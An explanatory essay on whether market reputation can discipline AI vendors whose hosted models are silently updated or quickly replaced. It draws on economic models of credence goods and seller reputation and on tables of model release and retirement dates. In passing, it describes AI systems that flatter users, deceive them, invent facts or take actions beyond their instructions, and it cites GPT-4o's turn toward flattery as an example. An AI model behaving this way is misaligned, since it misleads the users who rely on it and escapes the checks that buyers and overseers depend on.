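# Whether AI vendors can build a reputation when their models keep changing

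## The argument from the market, and what a buyer of AI is buying

Most people and firms that use large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, use hosted models. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and customers reach it through an app or an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). Customers have no copy of the model, and the provider can change it at any time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all sell access to hosted models and release new ones every few months.

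AI systems differ in how they behave as well as in what they can do. Some flatter users, invent facts or take unrequested actions more often than others. A disposition is a system's tendency to behave in such a way across many situations. One hope about the risks of AI is that the market will correct bad dispositions, because buyers will reward well-behaved systems and drop the others. Vendors would then have to earn a reputation, meaning what buyers expect of a seller based on what they have seen or heard of its past conduct. A reputation depends on a track record, which consists of the observed successes and failures of one identifiable system.

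### The argument and the people who make it

The argument has four steps. An AI system that misbehaves costs its users money, wastes their time or embarrasses them. The users notice. They move to a competitor or pay less. Vendors foresee this and build well-behaved systems to keep their customers.

The economist Robin Hanson made the market argument in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), an essay against a proposed moratorium on AI research. He expects many organisations to supply many AIs, with several similarly able competitors in each area, and he expects law and competition to push them all towards civil, lawful behaviour. In his view, makers and customers roughly choose the values implicit in an AI's actions, everyday use keeps revealing those values, and testers can probe them in unusual situations. When alignment goes wrong, "it is these organizations and their customers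 who mostly pay the price", so both have reason to monitor and test. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the core of the passage in *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023) and called it common sense.

Hanson qualified his case. Where failures might hurt outsiders more than the organisations responsible, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance. He also granted that competition sometimes leads firms to "cheat customers in ways they can't see", though he thinks this is rare. He gave this exception only one sentence, but it deserves more because much of what matters in an AI's disposition is hard for customers to see.

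Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth a business's money. Their main example is self-driving cars, where Waymo deployed cautiously and leads the field. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse safety outcomes and was heading for closure in 2025, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. They think safety caused much of the difference. That may be right, but Cruise fell behind in large part because a regulator, not its customers, took away its licence. The essay also offers social media feeds as a counterexample. When a car crashes, people can trace the harm to the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still dispute which harms feeds have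 caused, and market pressure has arguably not been enough to make them safe. An assistant that flatters someone for months seems more like a feed, because any harm would be hard to trace to the product.

Vendors make the argument too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Fortune (2023) that many of his early customers were enterprises that cared a lot about a model doing nothing unpredictable. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's safety-first positioning has assured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than those of its rivals. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes his sister and co-founder as saying, "No one says 'we want a less safe product'". This is weak evidence, since it is mostly a seller's account of why its customers buy. It also concerns the company's name, from which customers may or may not be able to infer much about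 the particular model they are using. And according to Time's *Inside Anthropic*, Dario Amodei had worried while at OpenAI that rapid scaling combined with market incentives could undermine safety.

### Why buyers may be unable to judge

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, set out the assumptions behind the argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), though they doubted that market incentives would be enough. They took the reasoning from the law-and-economics literature on product safety. The argument holds if companies know how safe their products are, and if consumers know too, either before release or from the harm that follows. Consumers must also prefer safer products and act on that preference, by refusing to buy less safe ones or paying less for them. Finally, the company must look far enough ahead to care about repeated dealings with the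 same customers and regulators.

They found most of these conditions doubtful for AI. Airline passengers cannot evaluate aviation software, and buyers of a complex machine-learning model are no better able to evaluate what they buy, especially since even specialists struggle to explain a neural network's decisions. Buyers who cannot assess a model's risk cannot factor it into what they pay. Companies may misjudge the risk too, and an overconfident company will underinvest in safety without meaning to cheat anyone.

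Buyers could instead wait and track failures after release. Askell and colleagues objected that this leaves customers and the public exposed in the meantime, which makes it a poor choice if some failures are irreversible. When products are replaced quickly, a system may also be off the market before enough failures have come in to judge it.

Some of the harm also falls on people who are not customers. A biased tool for pre-trial risk assessment hurts the accused, but the court system buys it. A company also cannot pay out more than it has, which limits the penalty for a very large disaster. If being first to market is worth a lot, competition gives each company a reason to cut its testing, which then gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. Askell and colleagues note that first-mover advantages do not always exist, and that their analysis covers the more pessimistic scenarios.

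Published safety research gives some indication of what vendors do when reputation is part of the incentive. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about making better use of human feedback in training, which helps stop chatbots offending people and makes them more useful. Two were about systems that are safe by design, one was about building small examples of deceptive models to study them, and none was about the risks of AI systems interacting with each other. Delaney and colleagues did not expect the companies' incentives to work on those last three areas to grow much. The count is a rough gauge because firms keep some research private, but the pattern is roughly what one would predict if customers reward the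 behaviour they can see.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists usually sort products by when the buyer can judge them. A buyer can judge a search good, such as clothing, by inspecting it before paying, and an experience good, such as wine, by using it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, which the buyer can hardly judge even afterwards. The usual examples in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's survey, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), are car repairs, medical treatment and a taxi ride in a strange city. Because car owners can hardly judge a repair, an old piece of advice is to have the mechanic leave the replaced part in the trunk.

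The literature uses "credence good" in two senses, and the difference matters for AI. In the first, customers don't know what they need but can tell whether the result was good. After a repair, for example, a driver can tell that the car runs but not whether it needed a new engine. In the second, customers know what they want but can't tell whether they got it, as with tuna sold as dolphin-safe.

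A hosted model has search, experience and credence qualities. Price and speed are search qualities, which buyers can check before they buy. Whether the model's code runs is an experience quality, which buyers learn through use. So is a habit of refusing harmless requests, which users discover within a day. Flattery is harder to classify. Users may well enjoy being agreed with, and would need to know what a candid answer looked like to see the problem. That makes flattery close to a credence quality, which buyers can't easily judge even after use. Successful deception is a credence quality almost by definition. An agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps) that exceeds its instructions may leave traces in a log, but these only help the buyer if somebody reads them.

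Whether AI is a credence good or an experience good therefore depends on the buyer. A bank can turn part of a credence good into an experience good by recording every action and running the same tests each week, but this costs money, and a private user mostly cannot do it. Kolt (2026), a legal scholar, warns that monitoring might not be effective, even alongside incentives and enforcement, for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

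Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested how well reputation works for goods of this sort in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Each customer needed a high-quality service with probability *h* and a low-quality one otherwise, without knowing which. A sufficient service was worth *v* to him, and an insufficient one was worth nothing. The seller learned what he needed, chose which quality to supply, and charged a price. An unrestrained seller who supplies low quality at the high price *p_h* earns *p_h − c_l*, instead of the *p_h − c_h* she would have earned from honest high-quality service, where *c_l* and *c_h* are her costs of supplying each quality. If the customer needed only low quality, he ends up with *v − p_h* whichever quality she supplied, and he cannot tell that she overcharged him.

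The experimenters tested markets with and without four features: liability for insufficient service, the customer's ability to verify which quality he received, competition between sellers, and reputation. Liability was crucial, while verifiability had at most a minor effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability, sellers often supplied too little quality and the market became no more efficient. Reputation had little effect, although earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, which Dulleck and colleagues discuss, had found that it helped in a market for experience goods.

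This should lower confidence in the market argument, though it is unclear by how much. In the laboratory, reputation meant only that customers could recognise a seller who had served them before. They could not find out how the seller had treated other people, whereas AI buyers can learn from journalists, independent testers and the many users who discuss their experiences. However, the laboratory customers always learned whether their problem had been solved, and users of a flattering assistant may never learn whether theirs was.

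Theoretical results are also mixed. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, model customers who cannot assess a service before or after buying it, and find no equilibrium free of fraud. Dulleck and Kerschbamer are more hopeful, provided that customers are alike, separating diagnosis from treatment is costly, and customers either can verify what they received or are protected by a liability rule. Customers of hosted models already cannot verify even their bill, according to *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), which compares these models to other credence goods and finds a significant incentive to overcharge. The paper adds that the market increasingly includes small providers with less reputation to lose.

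### What is behind a model name

Verification is difficult partly because the product's name refers to a system with many components. When a user sends a request, routing software selects the machine that will answer it, and sometimes the model. The provider adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the user usually does not see. A retrieval component may also add documents. The model then uses its weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, to compute a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Settings such as temperature control how random the choice of fragment is. Serving software and hardware do the arithmetic, sometimes at reduced precision to save money. The model may call tools, such as a web search, and separate misuse filters may block the request or the reply.

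Together, these layers make up the configuration. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that providers update them on their own schedules, often without changing the public name. A provider can change behaviour noticeably just by rewriting the system prompt, which takes minutes and no training, even though people tend to think of the weights as "the model".

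How much of an AI product a customer can keep from changing depends on what he bought. In a consumer app, the vendor controls nearly everything, including the system prompt, and the screen may show the product's name rather than the model's. A developer who uses the API writes his own instructions and requests a model by name. A name without a date, such as "gpt-4o", is an alias that the provider may point to a newer version. A name with a date, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", refers to a snapshot, which the provider offers as fixed. Of the products on the market, a snapshot comes closest to one that could build its own track record.

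Even snapshots change slightly. OpenAI used to return a short code with each answer to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026 by sending the same prompt with the same settings to six OpenAI model names. The steadiest of the six, a snapshot from May 2024, returned 37 codes, and the most common one appeared with only 18.8% of its answers. A customer therefore could not have used the codes to confirm that he was still getting the system he had tested. The figures do not establish that behaviour changed, because new hardware or software can change a code without affecting the answers, and OpenAI has never publicly documented exactly what the code means. OpenAI now lists the feature as deprecated and omits it from its newer interface.

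### Three kinds of change

Notation adapted from Ristea and Mavroudis helps distinguish different kinds of change. Let *r(i, t, u)* be the configuration that the name *i* refers to at time *t* for user *u*.

- **Announced replacement.** The vendor brings out a model under a new name, or tells customers that *i* now leads to a different one. Buyers know that the old record has stopped growing. They have to guess how much of it applies to the successor.
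- **Silent update.** Here *r(i, t₀, u)* and *r(i, t₁, u)* differ, the behaviour differs with them, and the vendor does not tell users when it happens. Buyers go on adding new observations to the old record as if they concerned one system. GPT-4o's lurch into flattery in April 2025 is the best-known example.
- **Variation by user or request.** At a single moment *r(i, t, u)* and *r(i, t, v)* differ, because the vendor is running an experiment on some of its users, releasing an update in stages, or applying different rules by region or type of account. Two customers can then report opposite experiences and both be right. A record that pools their reports describes an average of systems, which may match what neither of them used.

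A published test result has the same difficulty. Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim about a system "bound" if people can later match it to the configuration the testers examined. An unbound claim may have been true, but nobody can tell whether it applies to the system in front of them.

The market argument needs buyers to connect what they saw yesterday with what they are paying for today. Whether they managed it in any particular case comes down to four questions:

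1. **What changed under the name?** It may have been the weights, or only a prompt, a filter or the routing, and it may have reached some users and not others.
2. **How long did it take to notice?** This is the detection lag, the time between a change for the worse and buyers' learning of it. If the lag is longer than the version's life, buyers learn about a system they can no longer drop.
3. **What did the old record still say about the new behaviour?** A long run of good conduct is worth something after a change only if it would have helped a buyer to predict what came next.
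4. **What did the change cost the vendor?** The cost might be lost customers, lower prices or a hurried reversal. It might also come later, through carry-over: how far one version's record affects what buyers expect of the vendor's next version, and what they will pay for it.

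## How a seller's reputation works when the product keeps changing

Economists have long asked why a seller who could secretly cut quality would choose not to. Their usual answer is that cutting quality would risk future sales. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, separates two mechanisms behind this answer. He uses "trust" for the case where buyers expect a seller to do something and stop buying if it doesn't. He uses "reputation" for the case where buyers believe a seller to be something, such as competent or careful, and revise that belief as evidence comes in.

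Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), in *Seller Reputation*, similarly distinguish hidden actions from hidden information, and consider it more realistic to assume both are present. A consultant's results, for example, depend on both his skill and his effort. Likewise, an AI vendor can quietly serve a cheaper version of a model, which is a hidden action, and may be better or worse than its rivals at training well-behaved models, which is hidden information.

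### Why honest sellers must earn more than their costs

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagined a market in which no court enforces promises about quality. The product is an experience good, and buyers tell each other about its quality at no cost. A firm that cheats one customer therefore loses all its customers from the next period onwards, and it cannot re-enter the industry under a new name.

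Klein and Leffler showed that the threat of losing all future sales does not keep firms honest when competition has pushed the price down to the average cost of high quality. At that price an honest firm earns nothing extra on future sales, so losing them would not hurt it, and every firm would cheat. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the minimum quality, which they can check for themselves.

A price above cost solves the problem. It also raises the gain from cheating, since a cheating firm sells at the higher price too, but that firm collects the premium only once instead of every period. At an interest rate of 5%, a high enough price will keep the firm honest unless cheating would let it expand output by more than 20 times what it would have produced honestly. Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money" that consumers pay.

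These profits attract new firms, which compete by spending on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as a logo or an expensive sign. Klein and Leffler call this spending brand name capital, and it works like collateral. Even advertising that contains no information can reassure buyers, because it shows that the firm has a lot to lose.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how large the premium must be. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives the derivation. Suppose that high quality costs *c_h* per unit, the lowest quality costs *c_l*, and the interest rate per period is *r*. Buyers judge a seller by the quality it supplied last period. A seller with a good name can cut quality, pocket *p − c_l* once and leave the market, or it can stay honest and earn *p − c_h* in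 every period. Honesty pays if

*p ≥ c_h + r(c_h − c_l)*.

New sellers must start at the low price because nobody knows them yet, and they take a loss while they build a reputation. If the premium were larger than the formula requires, more sellers would enter because they could make a profit. The price therefore settles where the premium equals one period's interest on the saving from cheating.

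Shapiro then allowed for delays in learning about quality. If buyers learn about quality *n* periods after the fact, *(1 + r)^n − 1* replaces *r*. If they fail to observe the true quality with probability *γ* in each period, *r/(1 − γ)* replaces *r*. With interest of 2% and a 90% chance of failing to observe the true quality in each period, the premium rises from 2% of the saving to 20%. He gives a safety feature as an example of an attribute that buyers may struggle to detect even after purchase.

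### A simple condition

The same reasoning gives a rough condition for an AI vendor, illustrated here with round numbers that do not come from any vendor's accounts.

A vendor earns a margin *m* per month from a hosted model. It can save a further *s* per month by secretly lowering quality, for example by serving a cheaper model or cutting back on the testing that catches bad dispositions. Buyers find out after a detection lag of *L* months. The vendor then restores quality but loses a share *q* of its margin in every later month. Money received one month later is worth *d* times as much, where *d* is slightly less than 1.

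An honest vendor's earnings are worth *m/(1 − d)* today. A vendor that cuts quality earns *m + s* for *L* months and *(1 − q)m* per month after that. Honesty pays if

*m/(1 − d) ≥ [(m + s)(1 − d^L) + d^L(1 − q)m]/(1 − d)*,

which simplifies to

*s/m ≤ q·d^L/(1 − d^L)*.

The left side is the monthly saving as a multiple of the honest margin. The right side is the largest multiple at which honesty still pays. The table gives this limit for *d* = 0.98, which makes a dollar received in a year worth about 78 cents today.

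| Detection lag | All future margin lost (*q* = 1) | Half lost (*q* = 0.5) | A tenth lost (*q* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 49 | 24.5 | 4.9 |
| 6 months | 7.8 | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| 12 months | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| 24 months | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

Suppose a vendor charges $100 for a service that costs $80 to run properly and $60 to run badly. Its margin is $20, and it would save another $20 by running the service badly, so *s/m* is 1. If being discovered would lose it all its future margin, it stays honest even when discovery takes two years. If it would lose only a tenth of that margin, a lag of six months is too long to keep it honest.

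Suppose competition pushes the price down to $85. The margin falls to $5, the saving is still $20, and *s/m* rises to 4. A one-year lag is then too long even if every customer would leave. This is Klein and Leffler's point again, and it is a problem for the market argument, which relies on several similarly able competitors. Those competitors give buyers alternatives, but they can also reduce the profits that give a vendor a reason to keep its customers.

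When *q* = 1, the condition matches Shapiro's formula for late news. The margin must be at least 2% of the saving if the lag is one month, 13% if it is six months and 62% if it is two years. As in Shapiro's analysis of minimum standards, a rule that stops vendors from going below a certain quality reduces *s*, so a smaller margin is enough to keep them honest.

The condition assumes that detection is certain once *L* months have passed, and it leaves out harm to people who aren't customers. It also leaves out the possibility that a vendor might gain customers by cutting quality if the change makes the product more pleasant to use, as flattery may.

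### How silent updates and retired versions weaken the penalty

Customers take longer to notice a change in quality when a vendor updates a model without telling them. When a vendor announces a new version, customers know to test it again and can connect a run of bad answers to the date of the change. After a silent update, customers who get a bad answer may blame chance or their own instructions. Language models' answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so customers need to see many bad ones before they can rule out chance.

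Old results also make a recent change harder to see. Suppose a system fails 2% of its first 1,000 tasks, and then an unannounced update raises its failure rate to 10%. After another 100 tasks, the combined record shows 30 failures in 1,100, or 2.7%. The overall rate has barely risen, although the system now fails five times as often.

Klein and Leffler noted that the premium must be higher when customers communicate imperfectly, when they forget, and when new customers arrive who know nothing of the past. A fast-growing AI product has many users who never saw how it behaved a few months ago. Rogerson's *Reputation and Product Quality* (1983) is more encouraging. He modelled buyers who judge quality imperfectly even after use, and found that better firms still end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in more new ones. This result depends on buyers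 being more satisfied, on average, when quality is higher, but if a model flatters its users, they may be more satisfied when quality is lower.

Replacing a model mostly affects *q*. By the time buyers learn that a version behaved badly, the vendor may have retired it. Buyers can then attribute the fault to a version they no longer use. A longer detection lag, *L*, makes this more likely, so it can also lower *q*.

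Forgiving a vendor in this way can be reasonable, because an old fault is weaker evidence about a new version if that version really is different. Cabral also shows that some leniency makes sense when good products sometimes fail. If buyers boycotted a seller forever after one breakdown, no seller would survive. Buyers can instead stop buying for a limited time, or some can leave while others stay. But the penalty still has to be large enough to deter cheating. Even if moving on to the new version is sensible for each buyer, together their choices may leave the vendor with little reason to be careful.

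Sellers can also escape a bad reputation by changing names. In Cabral's primer, a seller who can create names at no cost will build trust under one, cheat, and come back under another. Buyers protect themselves by paying less for unfamiliar names, because many of the sellers using them have just failed under another name. Suppose that half of all new sellers are good, that good sellers succeed 90% of the time and bad ones 50%, and that every seller who fails in the first of two periods takes a new name. Then, by Cabral's formula, about 42% of the sellers using new names are good, instead of 50%.

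AI vendors retire successful versions as well as failed ones, so buyers can't infer from a new version number that the vendor is hiding problems with the old one. They have to rely on the reputation of the company's name, which usually stays the same.

However, silence may sometimes raise *q*. Klein and Leffler observed that when buyers can't tell which firm made a product, one firm's poor quality reduces sales across the whole industry. Similarly, customers who can't tell a company's versions apart may hold a fault in one version against everything the company sells, while customers who know the version number can distrust only that version.

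### The company's name as what lasts

If each version is replaced too quickly to build a track record, perhaps the company can have a reputation instead. Kreps (1990) made the main theoretical argument for this in *Corporate culture and economic theory*. Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, describes the firm in Kreps's theory as an intangible name. The people who make decisions under the name are there only briefly, but each has a stake in keeping its reputation good.

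The study notes *Kreps (1990)* (2016) set out the game with numbers. A buyer decides whether to trust a seller, who then decides whether to honour or abuse that trust. Without trust, both get 0. If the seller honours the trust, both get 1. If she abuses it, she gets 2 and the buyer loses 1. In a single round she would abuse it, so the buyer stays away. If the game repeats forever, she will honour the trust as long as she values next period's income at half or more of today's.

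Kreps then replaced the long-lived seller with a series of sellers who each last one period. Each seller buys the firm's name at a price *P* and sells it at the end for the same price, unless she has abused customers' trust, which makes the name worthless. She ends up with *−P + 1 + P* = 1 if she honours the trust and 2 − *P* if she abuses it. She therefore behaves well if *P* is greater than 1, even though she will be gone next period.

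An AI company can work in a similar way. The team responsible for one version may care little about complaints that arrive after that version is retired, but the company's owners will want to sell the next version under the same name. This keeps *q* in the earlier condition above zero after a version disappears.

Itoh also stresses Kreps's point that no contract can cover every situation, so people may disagree about whether a firm acted fairly after something unforeseen happens. Kreps thought that a firm's culture provides simple principles for judging this. The theory suits AI well because no contract can list everything a language model might do, so buyers need some shared idea of what good conduct would have been. Some vendors publish principles that could serve this purpose.

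The study notes also list weaknesses in the model, including that buyers trust the name only because everyone expects them to, and that an equilibrium in which nobody trusts anybody is equally possible. A name also doesn't improve when its owners behave well. Tadelis (2001), in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, obtained more realistic behaviour by assuming that sellers differ in ability and that clients can't see when a name changes hands. The price of a name then rises after a success and falls after a failure. But better sellers can't set themselves apart by buying better names, so a good name doesn't guarantee that its current owner is a good seller. Buyers of a hosted AI model face a similar difficulty when they can see the name but not what the vendor is running under it.

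Another group of economic models covers companies that sell several products under one brand. Wernerfelt (1988), in *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality*, treated an established brand as a bond that a firm puts at risk when it uses the name on a bad new product, because buyers may conclude that both products are bad. Cabral (2000), in *Stretching Firm and Brand Reputation*, assumed that each firm has one level of quality across everything it sells. In his model, when two firms have equally good records, the higher-quality firm is more willing to use its name on a new product, so buyers can treat the use of the name as a sign of quality.

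These results depend on the firm choosing whether to put an established name on a new product. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI usually sell successive models under established names whatever their quality, so buyers learn little from seeing the name on another one. Wernerfelt's bond might still discipline a vendor, but only if a bad version would damage sales of the others. Cabral's assumption of a single quality level is also doubtful for models' dispositions. Successive models from one company share staff, methods and often data, which should make them somewhat alike, but a change in training can make a model much more prone to flatter users without any change in its developers' skill.

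In Thal's model in *On the Signaling and Feedback Effects of Umbrella Branding* (2007), the decision to sell two products under one brand can itself signal that their qualities are correlated, even if the products share no technology. Each product's successes and failures then affect what buyers think of the other.

*Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality* (2004) finds that a shared brand can lead a firm to supply high quality where it otherwise would not, when buyers have an intermediate chance of detecting low quality. Presumably a shared brand does little if buyers almost never notice low quality and is unnecessary if they nearly always do. An AI company's name would then be more useful against rude answers or broken code than against skilful deception, which buyers are less likely to notice.

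Rasmusen (2012) starts from Klein and Leffler's model and finds that a firm can carry a reputation from one product to another only if it has a monopoly on at least one of them. Without a monopoly, a firm earns a premium on each product just large enough to guarantee that product, with nothing left over to guarantee another. If he is right, a large company's profits from older businesses can guarantee the behaviour of its AI models, provided that customers of those businesses would leave if the models behaved badly.

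### Why change can also keep a seller careful

Change can also help reputation work. A seller who never changes can become complacent, because buyers who have made up their minds hardly react to new evidence.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that a seller who only imitates a commitment to high quality can keep her reputation for a long time, but not forever. Buyers in their model observe quality imperfectly and don't know whether a seller is committed to high quality by nature or is an ordinary seller who provides it only when it is profitable. An ordinary seller can at first gain by imitating a committed one. As her record improves, buyers become nearly certain that she is committed and attribute any bad result to chance, so she can cut quality at little cost. But repeated cuts produce more bad results than chance would,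 and buyers eventually learn that she is an ordinary seller.

The result depends on the seller's type staying fixed. Cabral's primer shows what happens when it can change. In its model, a seller either cannot do good work or can do it with effort. If her type is fixed, one success proves that she is capable, and after that she has no reason to try. If her type switches with probability *λ* each period, buyers who see a success in one period believe with probability only 1 − *λ* that she is still capable in the next. She has to keep proving it, so she keeps making an effort until the last period.

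Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, had found the same thing in a model of managers whose pay depends on how able the market thinks they are. A manager's results reflect his ability, his effort and luck. Neither he nor the market knows his ability, so he works hard to make it look high. Suppose that each month the market gives weight *w* to the newest results and 1 − *w* to its old opinion. One dollar's worth of extra performance this month then raises his future pay by

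*d·w/(1 − d(1 − w))*

dollars in present value. With *d* = 0.98, this comes to 83 cents if *w* is 0.1, 33 cents if *w* is 0.01 and 5 cents if *w* is 0.001. If ability is fixed, *w* shrinks towards zero as the record grows, and effort shrinks with it. If ability drifts, old results go out of date, *w* settles at some level above zero and the manager keeps working.

Mailath and Samuelson applied this idea to firms in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2001). Only competent firms can choose to make an effort. Firms sometimes change owners without their customers noticing. Because a new owner may be inept, customers never become certain that a firm is competent, so a competent firm keeps making an effort to show that it still is.

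The economic model that best fits AI vendors may be the one in *Reputation for Quality* by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2013). In it, a firm's quality stays the same until a random moment, when the firm's current investment determines the new quality. AI releases are similar, since a version's dispositions depend heavily on the work done before release. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn found that a firm's incentives depend on the kind of news that reaches buyers. If buyers learn from events that reveal good quality, firms with poor reputations have the most reason to invest. If buyers learn from events that reveal bad quality, firms with good reputations have the most reason to invest, and a firm with a bad reputation may give up because another scandal would do it little further harm. Much of what the public hears about AI dispositions is bad news, since few people report that an assistant didn't deceive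 them.

These reputation models partly support the hope that frequent releases keep vendors careful. A company that has released ten good AI models still has to show that the eleventh is good, so its record can't protect it completely. There are two difficulties, though.

For a reputation to work, a seller's past must still help predict its future. In Cabral's example, if *λ* is one half, a seller who was capable yesterday is as likely as not to be capable today. Buyers would then learn nothing from the seller's record, and effort would earn no later reward. Change helps when a good disposition usually, but not always, survives into the next version. How well one version's record predicts the next version's behavior is partly a statistical question.

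Buyers must also know how often changes happen. In Holmström's model, employers give recent results more weight because they know that ability drifts. Mailath and Samuelson's customers can't see individual takeovers, but they know how often takeovers happen. Buyers who believe that a hosted model has stayed the same will give too much weight to its old record, and the vendor will face the same weak incentives as a seller whose type never changes. Announced replacements can therefore strengthen a vendor's incentives, but silent updates can do so only if buyers have learned to expect them and keep testing for them.

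### Where AI vendors fit these models

Several of Klein and Leffler's assumptions fit AI vendors. Customers buy often, since many subscriptions run by the month and API customers usually pay for what they use. Klein and Leffler expected less cheating when customers repurchase quickly. They also pointed out that a firm needs a smaller premium to stay honest if buyers expect its sales to grow, because it has more future business to lose. The AI market is growing, so vendors may stay honest on thinner margins than a mature firm could.

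Some of an AI vendor's spending is better collateral than the rest. Klein and Leffler counted only spending that a firm can't recover if its customers leave. Spending on training fits this description, since a vendor can't easily turn a finished model into something else of equal value. Data-centre chips fit it less well, because the vendor can rent them out or sell them. The collateral in any one model also shrinks quickly, since a vendor that will replace a model in three months has only three months of that model's sales left to lose.

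A known end date weakens a seller's incentive to maintain quality more than a short product life does. Klein and Leffler showed that if buyers and sellers both know the last period in advance, no price premium can keep quality up in that period, because the seller has no future sales to lose. Buyers foresee this and won't pay for high quality in that period, so the period before it becomes the effective last one, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A model version with a published retirement date is in this position if one considers only its own sales, but a company with no planned end is not. The company's reasons to look after a version in its last months are the effect on its reputation for the next version and any contracts or laws that apply.

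The assumption that sellers know what they are selling fits AI vendors worst. In Klein and Leffler's model, the firm knows its quality and chooses whether to cheat. AI vendors do make some choices like this, such as whether to serve a model at lower precision to save money. But a vendor often doesn't know that a new model flatters people more than the old one did, and Askell and colleagues warned that companies may misjudge how risky their systems are. In such cases the detection lag applies to the vendor too. Fear of losing customers can't stop it from shipping a fault it hasn't noticed. At most, that fear can lead the vendor to spend more on looking for faults, and the benefit depends on how well its tests work. Holmström's model, in which the manager doesn't know his own ability, describes this situation better than one about cheating.

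Buyers must also care enough about dispositions to act on what they learn. According to Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, how well reputation works depends on how uncertain buyers are about the seller, how fast buyers learn and share what they know, how much the seller values the future, and how sensitive demand is to reputation. They also advise researchers to specify what a seller has a reputation for. A vendor could have an excellent reputation for its models' code and a poor one for their candour, and a customer who mainly needs code might reasonably stay. Moving to a rival may also mean rewriting prompts and repeating tests. If enough customers stay for these reasons, *q* will be small even when everyone learns of a fault on the day it appears.

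## How long a model version lasts and how much its record can show

Vendors keep a model version available long after they release a newer one. Buyers who always use the latest model have a few weeks with each version, while buyers who stay with one they know can often keep it for a year or more. The time buyers spend with a version limits how much evidence they can gather about it, and that evidence becomes less useful when they move to the next one.

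### How long versions last

The table covers five OpenAI models and seven versions of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's main product lines. After a model's retirement date, requests to it through the vendor's own API fail.

| Version | Released | Next version | Days until next version | API retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 98 | 11 Dec 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 28 | 1 Apr 2027 |
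| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.4 | 84 | none announced |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 49 | none announced |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 75 | none announced |
| Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Opus 4.1 | 75 | 15 Jun 2026 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 111 | 5 Aug 2026 |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | Opus 4.6 | 73 | 22 Jan 2027 |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | Opus 4.7 | 70 | not before 5 Feb 2027 |
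| Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 42 | not before 16 Apr 2027 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | Opus 5 | 57 | not before 28 May 2027 |
| Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 60 | not before 24 Jul 2027 |

Most of the release dates come from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps data on AI models. The retirement dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and from the list OpenAI keeps for developers, as they stood in late 2026.

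These twelve versions were the newest in their line for a median of about ten weeks, but customers could use them for much longer. Anthropic retired Opus 4 after 13 months and Opus 4.1 after exactly a year. GPT-5 will have been available for 16 months when OpenAI shuts it down.

People who use the ChatGPT app have less time with each model version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that the company removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT after 190 days, on the same day as GPT-4o, and removed GPT-5.1 after 118 days. OpenAI can replace models even faster in the tools for office work and programming. GPT-6 Sol arrived there on 22 September 2026, and GPT-6.1 Sol began replacing it a week later, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. endoflife.date, a site that tracks the lifetimes of software products, gives 17 November as the release date of GPT-6.2 Sol.

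A model can lead the field for much less time than it stays available. Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into an index of capability. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days from March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so a stricter rule would lengthen some of these leads. Existing customers lose nothing when another model takes the lead. GPT-5 led for 61 days, about an eighth of its life in the API.

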